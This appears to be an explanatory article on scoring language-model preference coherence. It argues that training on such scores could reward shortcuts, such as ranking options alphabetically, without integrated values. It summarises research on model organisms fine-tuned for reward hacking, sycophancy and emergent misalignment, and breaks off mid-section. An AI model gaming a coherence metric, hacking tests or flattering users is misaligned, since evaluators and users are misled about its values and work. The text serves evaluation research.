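# How a language model could score well on preference coherence without having integrated values

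## How the coherence of a model's preferences is scored

Preference coherence is the degree to which a language model's choices between outcomes fit together as if they came from a single ranking. If someone asks a model whether it would prefer a new kayak or a fall in global poverty, it will give an answer. Researchers who want to know whether anything stable lies behind such answers ask thousands of similar questions and look for contradictions. They report the result as a coherence score, which can be any number that describes how well the choices fit together.

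Some researchers read a high score as a sign that the model has values of its own. A coherence score is also easy to compute automatically, so a developer could train a model by rewarding it for avoiding contradictions. The model might learn to weigh outcomes in a stable and sensible way, or it might learn a trivial rule that produces no contradictions but has nothing to do with values, such as preferring whichever outcome comes first in the alphabet.

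### What counts as coherent

The standard comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Preferences are coherent if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes x and y, the agent prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When both properties hold over a finite set of outcomes, a utility function can assign every outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 900, 5 and −40.

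Conversely, if you assign an arbitrary number to each outcome on a list and always choose the outcome with the higher number, your choices will be transitive, whatever the numbers stand for.

In this literature, a model "prefers" x to y if it picks x more often than y when a researcher offers both. This definition doesn't imply that the model feels anything about either option.

### Asking the questions

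Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure that much of the later work copies in *Utility Engineering*. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from the personal ("You receive a kayak") to the global (an asteroid devastates the Earth, or Japan grants citizenship to some AIs). Each question presents two of them, labelled Option A and Option B, as observations about the state of the world. The model is asked which implied state it would prefer and must reply with only "A" or "B", which makes this a forced choice. These are stated preferences, since nothing happens as a result of the answer.

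A language model's replies are partly random, so at the usual settings the same prompt can produce "A" one time and "B" the next. Some models also tend to pick whichever option comes first. Researchers therefore repeat the question and use an order swap, which means asking it again with the two options reversed. Mazeika and colleagues collected ten answers in each order, or twenty per pair.

The preference probability, P(x over y), is the share of the model's answers that favour x. Suppose x is a kayak and y is a horse, and the model chooses the kayak in nine of ten answers when it is Option A and in seven of ten when it is Option B. That is 16 of 20 answers, so P(x over y) is 0.8. Some researchers skip the repeated sampling. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers before it produces one.

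Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair twenty times would take about 2.5 million answers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked about only 8,965 pairs, roughly 7% of the total, and let an algorithm choose most of them. The algorithm starts with a random set of pairs in which each outcome is compared with two others, and makes a first estimate of the utilities. It then mostly picks pairs whose estimated utilities are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons, and it estimates the utilities again after each batch. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, had only 144 teaching scenarios to compare and could ask about all 10,296 pairs, ten times each.

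### Cycle rate

The most direct coherence score measures how often a model's preferences violate transitivity. Evaluators sample three outcomes at random and record the model's choice between each pair. If the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, the choices form a cycle, and no ranking can reproduce them. The cycle rate is the share of sampled triples that form a cycle.

A model's cycle rate should be compared with the rate that random choices would produce. Three outcomes x, y and z form three pairs, so a model that flipped a fair coin to choose within each pair would produce eight equally likely combinations of choices. Six of these rank the outcomes in a consistent order. The other two are cycles, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, or the reverse. The random model would therefore have a cycle rate of 25%. Because three quarters of triples would be free of cycles by chance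 alone, a cycle rate of 10% is closer to chance than it may appear.

### Decisiveness

Decisiveness is how far a model's choice probabilities are from 50/50 on average. Mazeika and colleagues report it as average confidence, which is the share of answers that went to the more popular option in each pair, averaged over all pairs. It ranges from 50% to 100%. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which compares 20 models, uses the mean distance from indifference. *Pre-training interventions* uses a scale from 0 for an ambivalent model to 1 for one that always picks the higher-ranked item.

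Small samples inflate this number. Twenty fair coin flips seldom split ten to ten, and the more common side gets 58.8% of them on average. With only ten flips, it gets 62.3%. This is why Mazeika and colleagues found an average confidence of 58.7% for a simulated model that answers "A" or "B" at random, and a real model at 60% would score barely higher than that.

A model can also be decisive without having ordered preferences. If it picked x over y, y over z and z over x all twenty times, it would still score 100%. Researchers use decisiveness as a rough stand-in for completeness, since a model that is seldom near 50/50 at least has a definite answer for most pairs.

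### The Thurstonian fit

The cycle rate looks at three outcomes at a time. The second main score asks whether one number per outcome can account for all the choices at once. The usual tool is a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who developed it in the 1920s for human comparisons. It treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. For each outcome o the utility follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean μ(o) and a variance σ²(o). On each occasion the model draws a utility for x and, independently, one for y, and the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x is then

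P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution: Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

If x's mean utility is 1 higher than y's and the two variances sum to 1, the fraction inside the brackets equals 1. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the formula predicts that the model picks x 84% of the time. If each variance is 1 instead, they sum to 2, the fraction falls to about 0.71 and the prediction falls to 76%. Equal means always give 50%. When the means differ, the prediction moves closer to 50% as the variances grow, and closer to 0% or 100% as the gap between the means widens.

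To fit the model, researchers adjust the means and variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. With 500 outcomes, the model has 1,000 adjustable parameters, which Mazeika and colleagues estimated from their 8,965 pairs. *Pre-training interventions* fixes the variance at 1 for every item and estimates only the means, a stricter model with half as many parameters.

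With this much freedom, a fit could look good just because it overfits the data. Researchers therefore test it on held-out pairs, which are comparisons they leave out of the fit. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), for example, sets aside 5% of all pairs before fitting. The model is predicted to prefer whichever option in a pair has the higher fitted utility, and the utility fit is the percentage of held-out pairs for which this prediction is right.

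Both outcomes in a held-out pair still appear in other comparisons used for fitting. The test checks, for example, whether the language model's choices between a kayak and a mug, and between a mug and a horse, predict its choice between the kayak and the horse. It does not check predictions about a held-out item, an outcome that appears in no comparison used for fitting. The Thurstonian model could not make such a prediction, because it has assigned no number to that outcome.

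The two sets of pairs also differ in difficulty. The algorithm that selects pairs for the fit tends to pick close calls, whereas Mazeika and colleagues drew the held-out pairs at random. A random draw from a list that contains both pet parrots and asteroid impacts will include many easy comparisons. Accuracy on such a set can be high even if the model's preferences among similarly appealing outcomes are quite inconsistent.

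### The results that started the debate

Mazeika and colleagues applied these measures to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models of very different sizes. They compared the scores with each model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used as a rough gauge of general ability. All the coherence scores improved as accuracy rose. MMLU accuracy correlated at 0.87 with average confidence, 0.76 with the utility fit, and −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate. The researchers report that the cycle rate fell below 1% in the largest models.

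The later conference version of the paper sets GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, beside the simulated model that answers at random:

| Score | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Utility fit on held-out pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Cycle rate, converted from the published logarithm | about 33% | about 2.5% |

Two of these cycle rates are odd. GPT-4o's rate is well above 1% even though it was among the strongest models in the set, so the headline figure cannot hold for all the top models. The random model's rate is above the 25% that coin flips should give. The treatment of ties may contribute to this, but the paper does not specify how it counts them.

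The basic contrast holds despite both oddities, because GPT-4o is far from random on every measure. Later work on newer models also supports it. For example, Autenrieth reports that 99.78% of triples were transitive for GPT-5.1. The evidence that coherence rises with ability is more mixed. *AI Revealed Preferences* found that cycles become rarer as models become more capable, with a correlation of −0.67 on comparisons drawn from Quora. When models with a strong lean towards one position were excluded, the correlation on those comparisons was still −0.60, but it was only −0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero, on a second set built from the work tasks in the benchmark GDPval.

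Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense", and more strongly as the models grow. Two later papers dispute this interpretation. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) checks whether better and worse versions of one outcome keep their order when each is compared with other outcomes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds more intransitivity than noise around a single ranking can explain, in every combination of model and data set it examines.

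### Conventions hidden in the scores

Several small scoring decisions have little effect when GPT-4o is compared with coin flips, but they matter much more once a model has an incentive to exploit them.

The most important scoring step is thresholding at 50%. To count cycles or check predictions, researchers record any probability above one half as "prefers x", so 11 answers out of 20 count the same as 20 out of 20. This can hide serious inconsistency. Suppose a model picks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, but x over z only 55% of the time. After thresholding there is no cycle, and the ranking x, y, z matches all three preferences. Yet a Thurstonian model with equal variances, fitted to the first two percentages, would predict x over z about 99.5% of the time, and no choice of variances could bring that prediction below 90%, which is still far above the observed 55%.

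Some researchers keep more of the information. *Multiple latent orderings* tests a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity: if x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, then x should beat z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The example fails this condition. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for one fixed order at two thresholds. The model must choose in line with that order at least 50% of the time in one version and at least 90% in the other. A model that follows its ranking 60% of the time on every pair passes only the first version.

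Exact ties need a rule of their own. Out of twenty answers, ten may go each way, and a threshold at 50% then gives no verdict. For a model that answers at random this happens on 17.6% of pairs, often enough to move its cycle rate a long way:

- If a tie can never form part of a cycle, the rate is about 14%.
- If a fresh coin flip settles each tie, it is 25%.
- If a tie counts as compatible with either direction, so that it can complete a loop, it is about 40%.

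These figures are calculated from coin-flip probabilities and are not evidence of which tie rule any laboratory uses. They show that two cycle rates are comparable only if both were computed with the same rule.

Ties are common partly because the prompt permits only "A" or "B" as a reply, so a model cannot state indifference directly, although decision theory allows it. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car and answered "A" in both orders, which averages to an exact tie. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They conclude that always picking "A" is a way of signalling indifference. As further evidence, they report that averaging over both orders makes the fit more accurate on held-out pairs across many models.

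The money example suggests that the lean towards "A" expresses indifference, because it appears just where the two options are close in value. The improvement in fit is weaker evidence, because averaging over both orders cancels the lean, and so should improve the fit, whether the lean expresses indifference or is a plain bias. *AI Revealed Preferences* applies a stricter standard, under which preferences are incoherent if a position bias produces cycles, whatever the cause.

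A model may refuse to choose, or write a paragraph instead of answering with a letter. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts such a reply as half a vote for each option. This moves the pair towards 50/50, so a refusal looks the same in the data as a balanced judgement.

### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government starts using them as instruments of policy. Pressure to raise a number rewards every way of raising it, including ways that don't improve what the number is meant to measure. A school that must raise its test scores can teach the subject better, or it can drill pupils on last year's questions. The worry with coherence scores is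 that a low cycle rate might be evidence about a model's values if nobody trained the model to have one, but much weaker evidence if somebody did.

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that does well on the training data without capturing what the designers intended. An image classifier trained on photographs of cows mostly in green fields may learn to recognise grass instead. It will label most photographs correctly but fail on a cow at the beach. Similarly, a shortcut to coherence is a rule that earns a high coherence score without integrated values behind it. Alphabetical order is an extreme case. A model that always chose the option that comes first alphabetically would have no cycles in its preferences and would be completely decisive. A utility function would also fit its choices almost perfectly, because each option's position in the list would be enough to predict them.

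As a working definition, an integrated value structure is a pattern of choices that stays the same when the options are reworded, responds to how much is at stake, balances several considerations, and carries over to new outcomes and other tasks. A model with one would make the same choice between two medical programmes if someone paraphrased both descriptions. Its choices would depend on whether a programme saved ten people or ten thousand, and it would weigh the number saved against cost and the risk of failure. It would also rank a new programme consistently with the others, and favour similar programmes when a user asked for help with a budget.

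One objection to this definition is that it asks for too much. In the decision-theoretic sense that Mazeika and colleagues adopt, coherent preferences already are a value system, and utilities only represent whatever values an agent holds. On that view, a model that ranks outcomes alphabetically has strange values, and requiring anything more imposes a human idea of what values should look like. People do not always meet the first condition either. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that many respondents reverse their choice between two public health programmes when the outcomes are described as lives lost instead of lives saved, and few would conclude that those respondents have no values.

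Another objection to the requirement to weigh considerations is that it seems to exclude absolute refusals. Someone who wouldn't lie for any amount of money is not weighing honesty against money, but the refusal still looks like a clear example of a value. A coherence score is no better suited to this case. Mazeika and colleagues concede that absolute prohibitions fit into a utility function only if some outcomes receive infinite values, and they describe utilities as necessary but not sufficient for a complete account of value.

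## What training on a coherence score rewards

To train a language model on a coherence score, a developer has it answer a batch of forced choices, and a program counts the contradictions. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to produce fewer of them in later batches. Nobody has to decide which answers are right, which keeps labeling costs low but also leaves unspecified what the model should prefer.

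### A penalty for contradictions

Most training methods grade one answer at a time, so they miss preference cycles, in which each answer can look reasonable by itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore propose grading related answers together. Their consistency function, φ, takes several questions with the model's answers and returns a higher number the better the answers fit together. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't.

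Pres and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, and to factual contradictions, among other cases. Preference cycles fit the same template. Take the three questions that compare x with y, y with z and z with x, and let φ be −1 if the answers form a loop. The average of φ over many triples is then the cycle rate with a minus sign, and the developer can train the model to maximise

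L(θ) + λ · E[φ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, L(θ) for its performance on ordinary training tasks, and E[φ] for the average of φ. The positive number λ sets how much contradictions lower the total. With λ = 2, a cycle rate of 10% lowers it by 0.2. Pres and colleagues call this a soft constraint, since training can leave some contradictions in place in exchange for better performance elsewhere. One way to maximise the total is reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers and the algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The consistency function can serve directly as the reward.

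They also warn of degenerate fixed points, where a model satisfies the consistency function and training has nothing left to correct, but the model's answers are useless. Their example is a model so cautious that it never gives an answer it could contradict. The same thing could happen in a forced-choice survey. If the evaluators counted a refusal as half a vote for each option and ignored cycles that included a tie, a model that refused every question would have a cycle rate of zero. A reward for decisiveness would rule out this solution, but it would not rule out a model that always chose the option that came first alphabetically.

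To avoid such outcomes, Pres and colleagues suggest training for consistency alongside objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or adding consistency training after ordinary training, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. How well the helpfulness objective prevents shortcuts depends on what it covers. It would stop a model from refusing everything, but it gives the model little reason to rank a kayak above a horse or the reverse.

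### Penalties from economic theory

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews uses representation theorems from decision theory to design penalties that count every kind of contradiction. A representation theorem states that an agent's behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if there is some objective for which that behaviour is the best choice. For example, an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive if and only if a utility function represents them. A program can check the axioms using only the model's answers, so the developer doesn't need to supply correct ones.

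Andrews describes three penalties. The first applies to probability estimates and measures how much an opponent could win for certain by betting against them. The second applies to investments under uncertainty, where a model should act on one set of beliefs and one utility function. The third, which is closest to ordinary preferences, applies to spending under a budget and is based on a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967.

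Suppose a model repeatedly receives an income and a list of prices, and decides how much of each good to buy. If it buys one basket when it could have afforded another, it reveals a preference for the basket it bought. These preferences can form a chain, such as when the model buys x when it could afford y, and y when it could afford z. The model's choices are contradictory if it also buys the last basket in a chain when the first would have cost strictly less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out this pattern. Afriat showed that purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if they maximise some utility function in which more is better.

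For example, suppose that the model has $10 to spend on each of two days:

- On Monday apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and it buys two apples and four loaves.
- On Tuesday apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and it buys four apples and two loaves.

Tuesday's basket would have cost $8 at Monday's prices, and Monday's basket would have cost $8 at Tuesday's prices. On both days the model bought the more expensive of the two baskets, and no utility function in which more is better can explain both purchases.

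The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such contradictions are. A program shrinks the budgets it uses to decide which baskets the model could have afforded, and the index is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the index is 0.8 because the rejected basket costs 80% of the budget on both days. Andrews's penalty is one minus the index, here 0.2. Purchases without contradictions have an index of 1 and a penalty of 0.

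The index can equal 1 even when the axiom fails, if a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that this mismatch has probability zero if the developer draws prices at random from a continuous range, the model spends its whole budget each time, and each purchase depends only on that occasion's prices and income.

The penalty might have little to correct in easy settings. Chen and colleagues (2023), whom Andrews cites, gave GPT-3.5 budgeting tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food, and found an average index above 0.997 in each domain. Their tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. Andrews expects the penalty to have more effect in richer settings, where a model has more opportunities to contradict itself.

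Andrews states that coherence does not restrict which objective explains a model's behaviour. A model that satisfies every axiom has some beliefs and some utility function, but both could be terrible. Andrews intends the penalties for "measurement and regularization, not a standalone objective". Regularization adds a term that steers training towards orderly solutions, while other terms determine what the model should do.

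Because the theorems are if-and-only-if results, a set of answers that satisfies all the axioms will also pass any other test of rationality on those same answers. A shortcut can earn a perfect score, as some mechanical budgeting rules do on Afriat's test, and exposing it then requires evidence other than more coherence tests on the same data.

Part of Andrews's proposal would make shortcuts harder: a developer could describe the same choice in several ways and increase the penalty when the model's answers contradict each other. This would catch a model that ranks options alphabetically, because a paraphrase usually changes the first letter, but not one that considers only a single real attribute of the options. Andrews also suggests giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role. A model without integrated values could then pass with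 one attitude to risk as a shopper and an unrelated one as an investor.

The paper contains no training experiment. The related experiments that Andrews cites mostly concern beliefs. For example, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a self-consistency loss and reduced one type of incoherence in the models' predictions.

### Every ranking earns the same score

A coherence score reveals little about the content of a model's preferences, as a short proof shows. An item-level rule gives each outcome o a score s(o) and picks whichever outcome scores higher. Assume that no two outcomes have the same score. If the rule picks x over y and y over z, then s(x) > s(y) and s(y) > s(z). So s(x) > s(z), and the rule picks x over z. Cycles of any length are impossible because they would require a score to be greater than itself. The proof works whether s(o) is the number of lives an outcome saves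 or the number of vowels in its description.

Conversely, an item-level rule can produce any ranking of n outcomes by giving the top outcome a score of n, the next n − 1, and so on. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 such rankings, which is six for three outcomes and about 10^1134 for the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used. A model that always followed any one of these rankings would have no cycles in its preferences and would be completely decisive.

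The utility fit can't separate them either, because the fitting program treats outcomes as labels with no meaning. If someone exchanged the descriptions "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid devastates the Earth", so that the model treated the asteroid impact as it had treated the kayak, the table of choices would have the same structure and the same expected score. The exact score depends a little on which comparisons the researchers use for fitting, since too few may leave the order of closely ranked outcomes uncertain.

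A high score is still hard to reach by luck. There are 2^124,750 (about 10^37,553) ways to answer one question about each of the 124,750 pairs, and only a tiny fraction of them are transitive. Specifying a full set of answers takes 124,750 bits, or yes-or-no facts. Specifying a ranking takes only about 3,767, and all the answers follow from it. Training for transitivity can supply the other roughly 121,000 bits, which make the answers consistent with one another, but none of the 3,767 that determine what the model prefers.

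Those bits have to come from somewhere else, and one possible source is the model's earlier training on human text. From that text it has learned that most people would rather receive a kayak than suffer an asteroid impact, and models such as GPT-4o already had fairly coherent preferences before anyone deliberately trained for them. Coherence training might then just remove noise from a sensible ranking. This is plausible for pairs on which the model already has a strong preference, but less so for close calls, where the initial lean is small and could have many causes.

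### How a small tilt becomes a ranking

The smallest possible example, with outcomes 1, 2 and 3, shows what happens to a small initial lean. Let p12, p23 and p31 be the probabilities that the model picks 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1. Let x, y and z now be the amounts by which p12, p23 and p31 differ from one half.

If the model answers the three questions independently, it can produce a cycle in two ways. It can follow all three of these preferences or reverse all three. The probability of a cycle is therefore

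(½ + x)(½ + y)(½ + z) + (½ − x)(½ − y)(½ − z) = ¼ + xy + yz + zx

For a model that flips coins, x, y and z are all zero and the result is the familiar 25%.

Training can reduce this probability by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes x, y and z a little in the direction that lowers it fastest. The slope with respect to x is y + z, so a step of size η replaces x with x − η(y + z), and y and z are updated in the same way.

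Each deviation is the sum of a common part and a remainder. The common part is the average of the three deviations, m = (x + y + z)/3, and it measures how strongly the model tends to go round the loop from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. The remainders, x − m, y − m and z − m, sum to zero and contain the lean towards a ranking. Substituting into the update shows that each step multiplies m by 1 − 2η and every remainder by 1 + η. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the tendency to loop and enlarges the lean, which keeps its direction because all three remainders grow by the same factor.

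Suppose the model initially picks 1 over 2 in 55% of answers and 2 over 3 in 55%, and is evenly split between 1 and 3. The deviations are (0.05, 0.05, 0). With a step size of 0.1, and with each probability stopping when it reaches 0 or 1, the calculation gives:

| Step | P(1 over 2) | P(2 over 3) | P(1 over 3) | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 25.3% |
| 10 | 54.7% | 54.7% | 58.3% | 24.4% |
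| 20 | 61.3% | 61.3% | 72.4% | 21.2% |
| 29 | 76.4% | 76.4% | 100% | 5.5% |
| 40 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.01% |

The model ends up ranking 1 over 2 over 3 almost without exception, although it had no preference between 1 and 3 at the start. The calculation doesn't depend on what caused the two initial leans of five percentage points. The model might have leaned toward outcome 1 over outcome 2 because it saves more lives, or because its description is shorter. If both leans had pointed the other way, the same steps would have produced 3 over 2 over 1, with equally few cycles.

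If all three deviations start at 0.05, the model's only tendency is to go round the loop, and training returns it to coin flips. If the model starts at exact coin flips, the slope is zero, so training has no direction to follow. In practice, though, training would estimate the slope from a limited sample of answers, and random variation in that sample would be enough to start the model leaning.

One safeguard that Pres and colleagues suggest, a penalty for drifting from the original model, would reinforce the same ranking here. Developers often measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If the original model made a choice with probability p, making that choice certain produces a divergence of ln(1/p). The total divergence is 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.69 = 1.89 for the ranking 1 over 2 over 3, 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.69 = 2.29 for the reverse ranking, and 2.09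 for each of the other four. The penalty therefore tends to preserve whatever leans the original model had, including accidental ones.

This illustration treats the three probabilities as independent, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many questions, so changing its answer to one will change its answers to others. This could matter a great deal, because a feature that shifts preferences in thousands of pairs in compatible directions might grow faster than one that affects only a few, since many triples would push it in the same direction. The number of lives at stake could be such a feature, but so could the length of the description. Until someone runs the experiment, we can only guess which would grow faster.

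### Making judges more transitive

Researchers have already trained language models to be more transitive when they judge text. Developers often use a model to pick the better of two texts, but they can't rank texts if the model's preferences form a cycle. These preferences are about the quality of texts, not states of the world, so the experiments bear on values only by analogy. The experiments also change the training data instead of adding a penalty.

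*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method called REPAIR. Given a set of inconsistent comparisons, it scores each item by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons the item took part in. It then ranks the items by score and generates a new set of comparisons that agree with the ranking. Liu and colleagues tested REPAIR on human comparisons of summaries, after reversing 10% of the labels at random to simulate noise. It turned the 14,800 noisy comparisons into 30,900 consistent ones.

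Versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, were trained and then tested on 200 examples. Transitivity was measured as the share of five-item sets that contain no cycle. Choosing by coin flip would score about 12%.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Five-item sets without a cycle | Same choice after an order swap | Consistent answer to the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
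| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired, plus negated questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the gain in transitivity came from ordinary training on noisy data. REPAIR added 3.5 points, while agreement with people stayed about the same. The last column, which covers negated questions, is the most relevant to shortcuts. A negated question asks, for example, which summary is worse instead of which is better, so a judge with a stable view of the summaries should reverse its answer. Training on the repaired data made the model more transitive but no better at this, and only direct training on negated questions helped. The model may have misread the negated questions, a common weakness in small models. Even so, its coherence improved on the properties in the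 training data and did not spread to a closely related one.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) filters the data instead of rewriting it. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, compare pairs of replies from 14 other models, with each pair shown in both orders. For each question, their program finds groups of replies among which the preferences run in a circle. It ranks the replies in each group by number of wins and discards every judgment that conflicts with that ranking. About 80% of the data remains.

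They then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on either the full or the filtered data. They measured the share of replies that belong to a circular cluster, which is much higher than a cycle rate because a few circular preferences can tie many replies into one cluster. Filtering lowered this share from 64.28% to 50.50% on average. Removing a random 20% of the data did not have this effect. When each model was tested on questions from its own dataset, the share was between 57% and 64% after random removal and between 44% and 49% after filtering. The filtered model was also more transitive than Qwen2.5-Max, which had supplied all its training judgments and scored 67.96%.

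Agreement with human annotators rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%. The smaller model may have learned to apply some criterion more consistently without that criterion getting any closer to human judgment. A judge that always preferred the longer reply, for example, would also be transitive. Or the model may have had little room to improve, since Yu and colleagues cite only 65.7% agreement between the human annotators themselves. The averages don't show which explanation is right.

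Other researchers remove conflicts during training. In *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model writes several replies to a prompt, and a judge compares every pair. Tests of current judges found conflicts in up to 6.7% of samples. A program deletes the fewest judgments needed to break every cycle, then rewards each reply according to its remaining wins minus its losses. The model that writes the replies learns from this consistent reward, but the judge doesn't change. The paper reports more stable training and better benchmark results than with several other reward schemes. However, each reported result is the peak across all training steps of two runs, so it gives little information about stability.

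Deleting as few judgments as possible does not identify the mistaken one. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. Before any deletion, A, B and C each score +1. The program can break the loop by deleting any one of its three judgments, but the choice changes which reply gets the highest score. If it deletes "C over A", A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0. If it deletes "A over B", B scores 2, C scores 1 and A scores 0. The filter in *ELSPR* handles such a loop more cautiously. It ranks replies by wins, so it treats these three as tied.

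### When consistency strengthens the wrong behaviour

Consistency training is a broader family of methods that reward a model for giving similar answers to related prompts or across repeated samples. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether it also strengthens bad habits. They worked with 108 "model organisms", open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave in one of four ways:

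- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task, for instance by writing code that works only on the known test cases.
- Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, here on material such as risky financial advice.
- Reliance on spurious correlations means using an accidental cue, such as the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review, to predict the rating.
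- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

Africa and Mani applied seven consistency methods. In five, the model generates its own training answers. For example, it may keep the answer it assigns the highest probability, or keep only answers it also gives in another format. The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with an added cue that encourages misbehaviour. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches the model to answer both prompts as it answers the plain one. Activation consistency training makes the model's internal activity similar on the two prompts.

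The results depended strongly on the type of failure. The table gives the share of runs across all methods in which each failure became rarer. It also gives the average percentage-point change in the failure rate for the two methods with paired prompts.

| Failure | Runs in which it became rarer | Activation consistency | Bias-augmented consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
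| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The other five methods mostly had smaller effects. Self-refinement, in which the model rewrites its own draft, raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. Individual runs varied so much that Africa and Mani treat the direction of the change as their main measure.

Africa and Mani explain the pattern by how stable each behaviour is. The reward-hacking models misbehaved in many different ways, so pressure to be consistent disrupted the misbehaviour. The sycophantic models followed a fixed template of praise and agreement, so their answers already matched one another and training strengthened the habit. To support this explanation, they compared the training answers that a small and a large Llama model produced for the same prompts, and found that the answers diverged about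 ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

The effect of training also depends on the model's starting point. Irpan and colleagues (2025) found that activation consistency training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani say their own result differs because Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, whose answers to plain prompts were usually honest. Sycophancy also rose far less in models that were already instruction-tuned. Among Llama 3.1 models, it rose by 19.8 points in the base versions and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned ones. This limits how far the result applies to commercial assistants, which are instruction-tuned.

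Africa and Mani also consider a developer who draws several independent answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that this selection raises the rate of misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and lowers it if they are less likely to be. In the first case, drawing more answers raises the rate further.

The proof works for any yes-or-no property, so it also covers shortcuts. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model independently and keeps the most coherent one. Each version has a 20% chance of adopting a shortcut that scores perfectly, and the others weigh considerations properly but occasionally contradict themselves. If the developer trains five versions instead of one, the chance of ending up with a shortcut rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. This assumes that shortcuts score higher than careful weighing,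 which may not be true but seems reasonable for simple rules, since they leave less room for error.

Selection explained only part of the results. For most combinations of method and failure, misaligned answers were about equally common at all score levels. Training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking about as well as choosing among several. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect probably comes from training a model on text unlike its usual output, whichever candidate the method picks. Sycophancy may be an exception, since it fell by 0.7 points when the model trained on its own unselected answers but rose by 4.2 points when the model trained on the answers to which it assigned the highest probability.

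These results show that, in models with artificially induced faults, rewarding agreement can strengthen bad behavior that was already stable. A shortcut such as always preferring the shorter description would be stable across many questions, though not necessarily across paraphrases. None of the seven methods targets transitivity, so the results don't show what a penalty on preference cycles would do.

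No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a language model on transitivity or utility fit and then checks whether it has learned a shortcut. Fine-tuning a model towards a chosen utility function does not test this, because the developer supplies the ranking. The nearest evidence comes from REPAIR and *ELSPR*, whose training data also included information about which texts people or a stronger model preferred. A direct test would remove that information, reward the model only for avoiding contradictions, and examine which of the many possible rankings it adopts.

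## Fixed tie-breaking rules and choosing by position

A forced-choice survey requires an answer even when a model has no preference between two outcomes. How the model picks that answer can greatly change its coherence scores without changing its values. It might break every tie by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, or always choose the option listed first.

### Ties within three classes

Suppose a model sorts a long list of outcomes into three equally large classes: good, neutral and bad. It always prefers an outcome from a better class and is indifferent between outcomes in the same class. For each pair within a class, it flips a coin once and repeats that answer whenever the pair comes up again.

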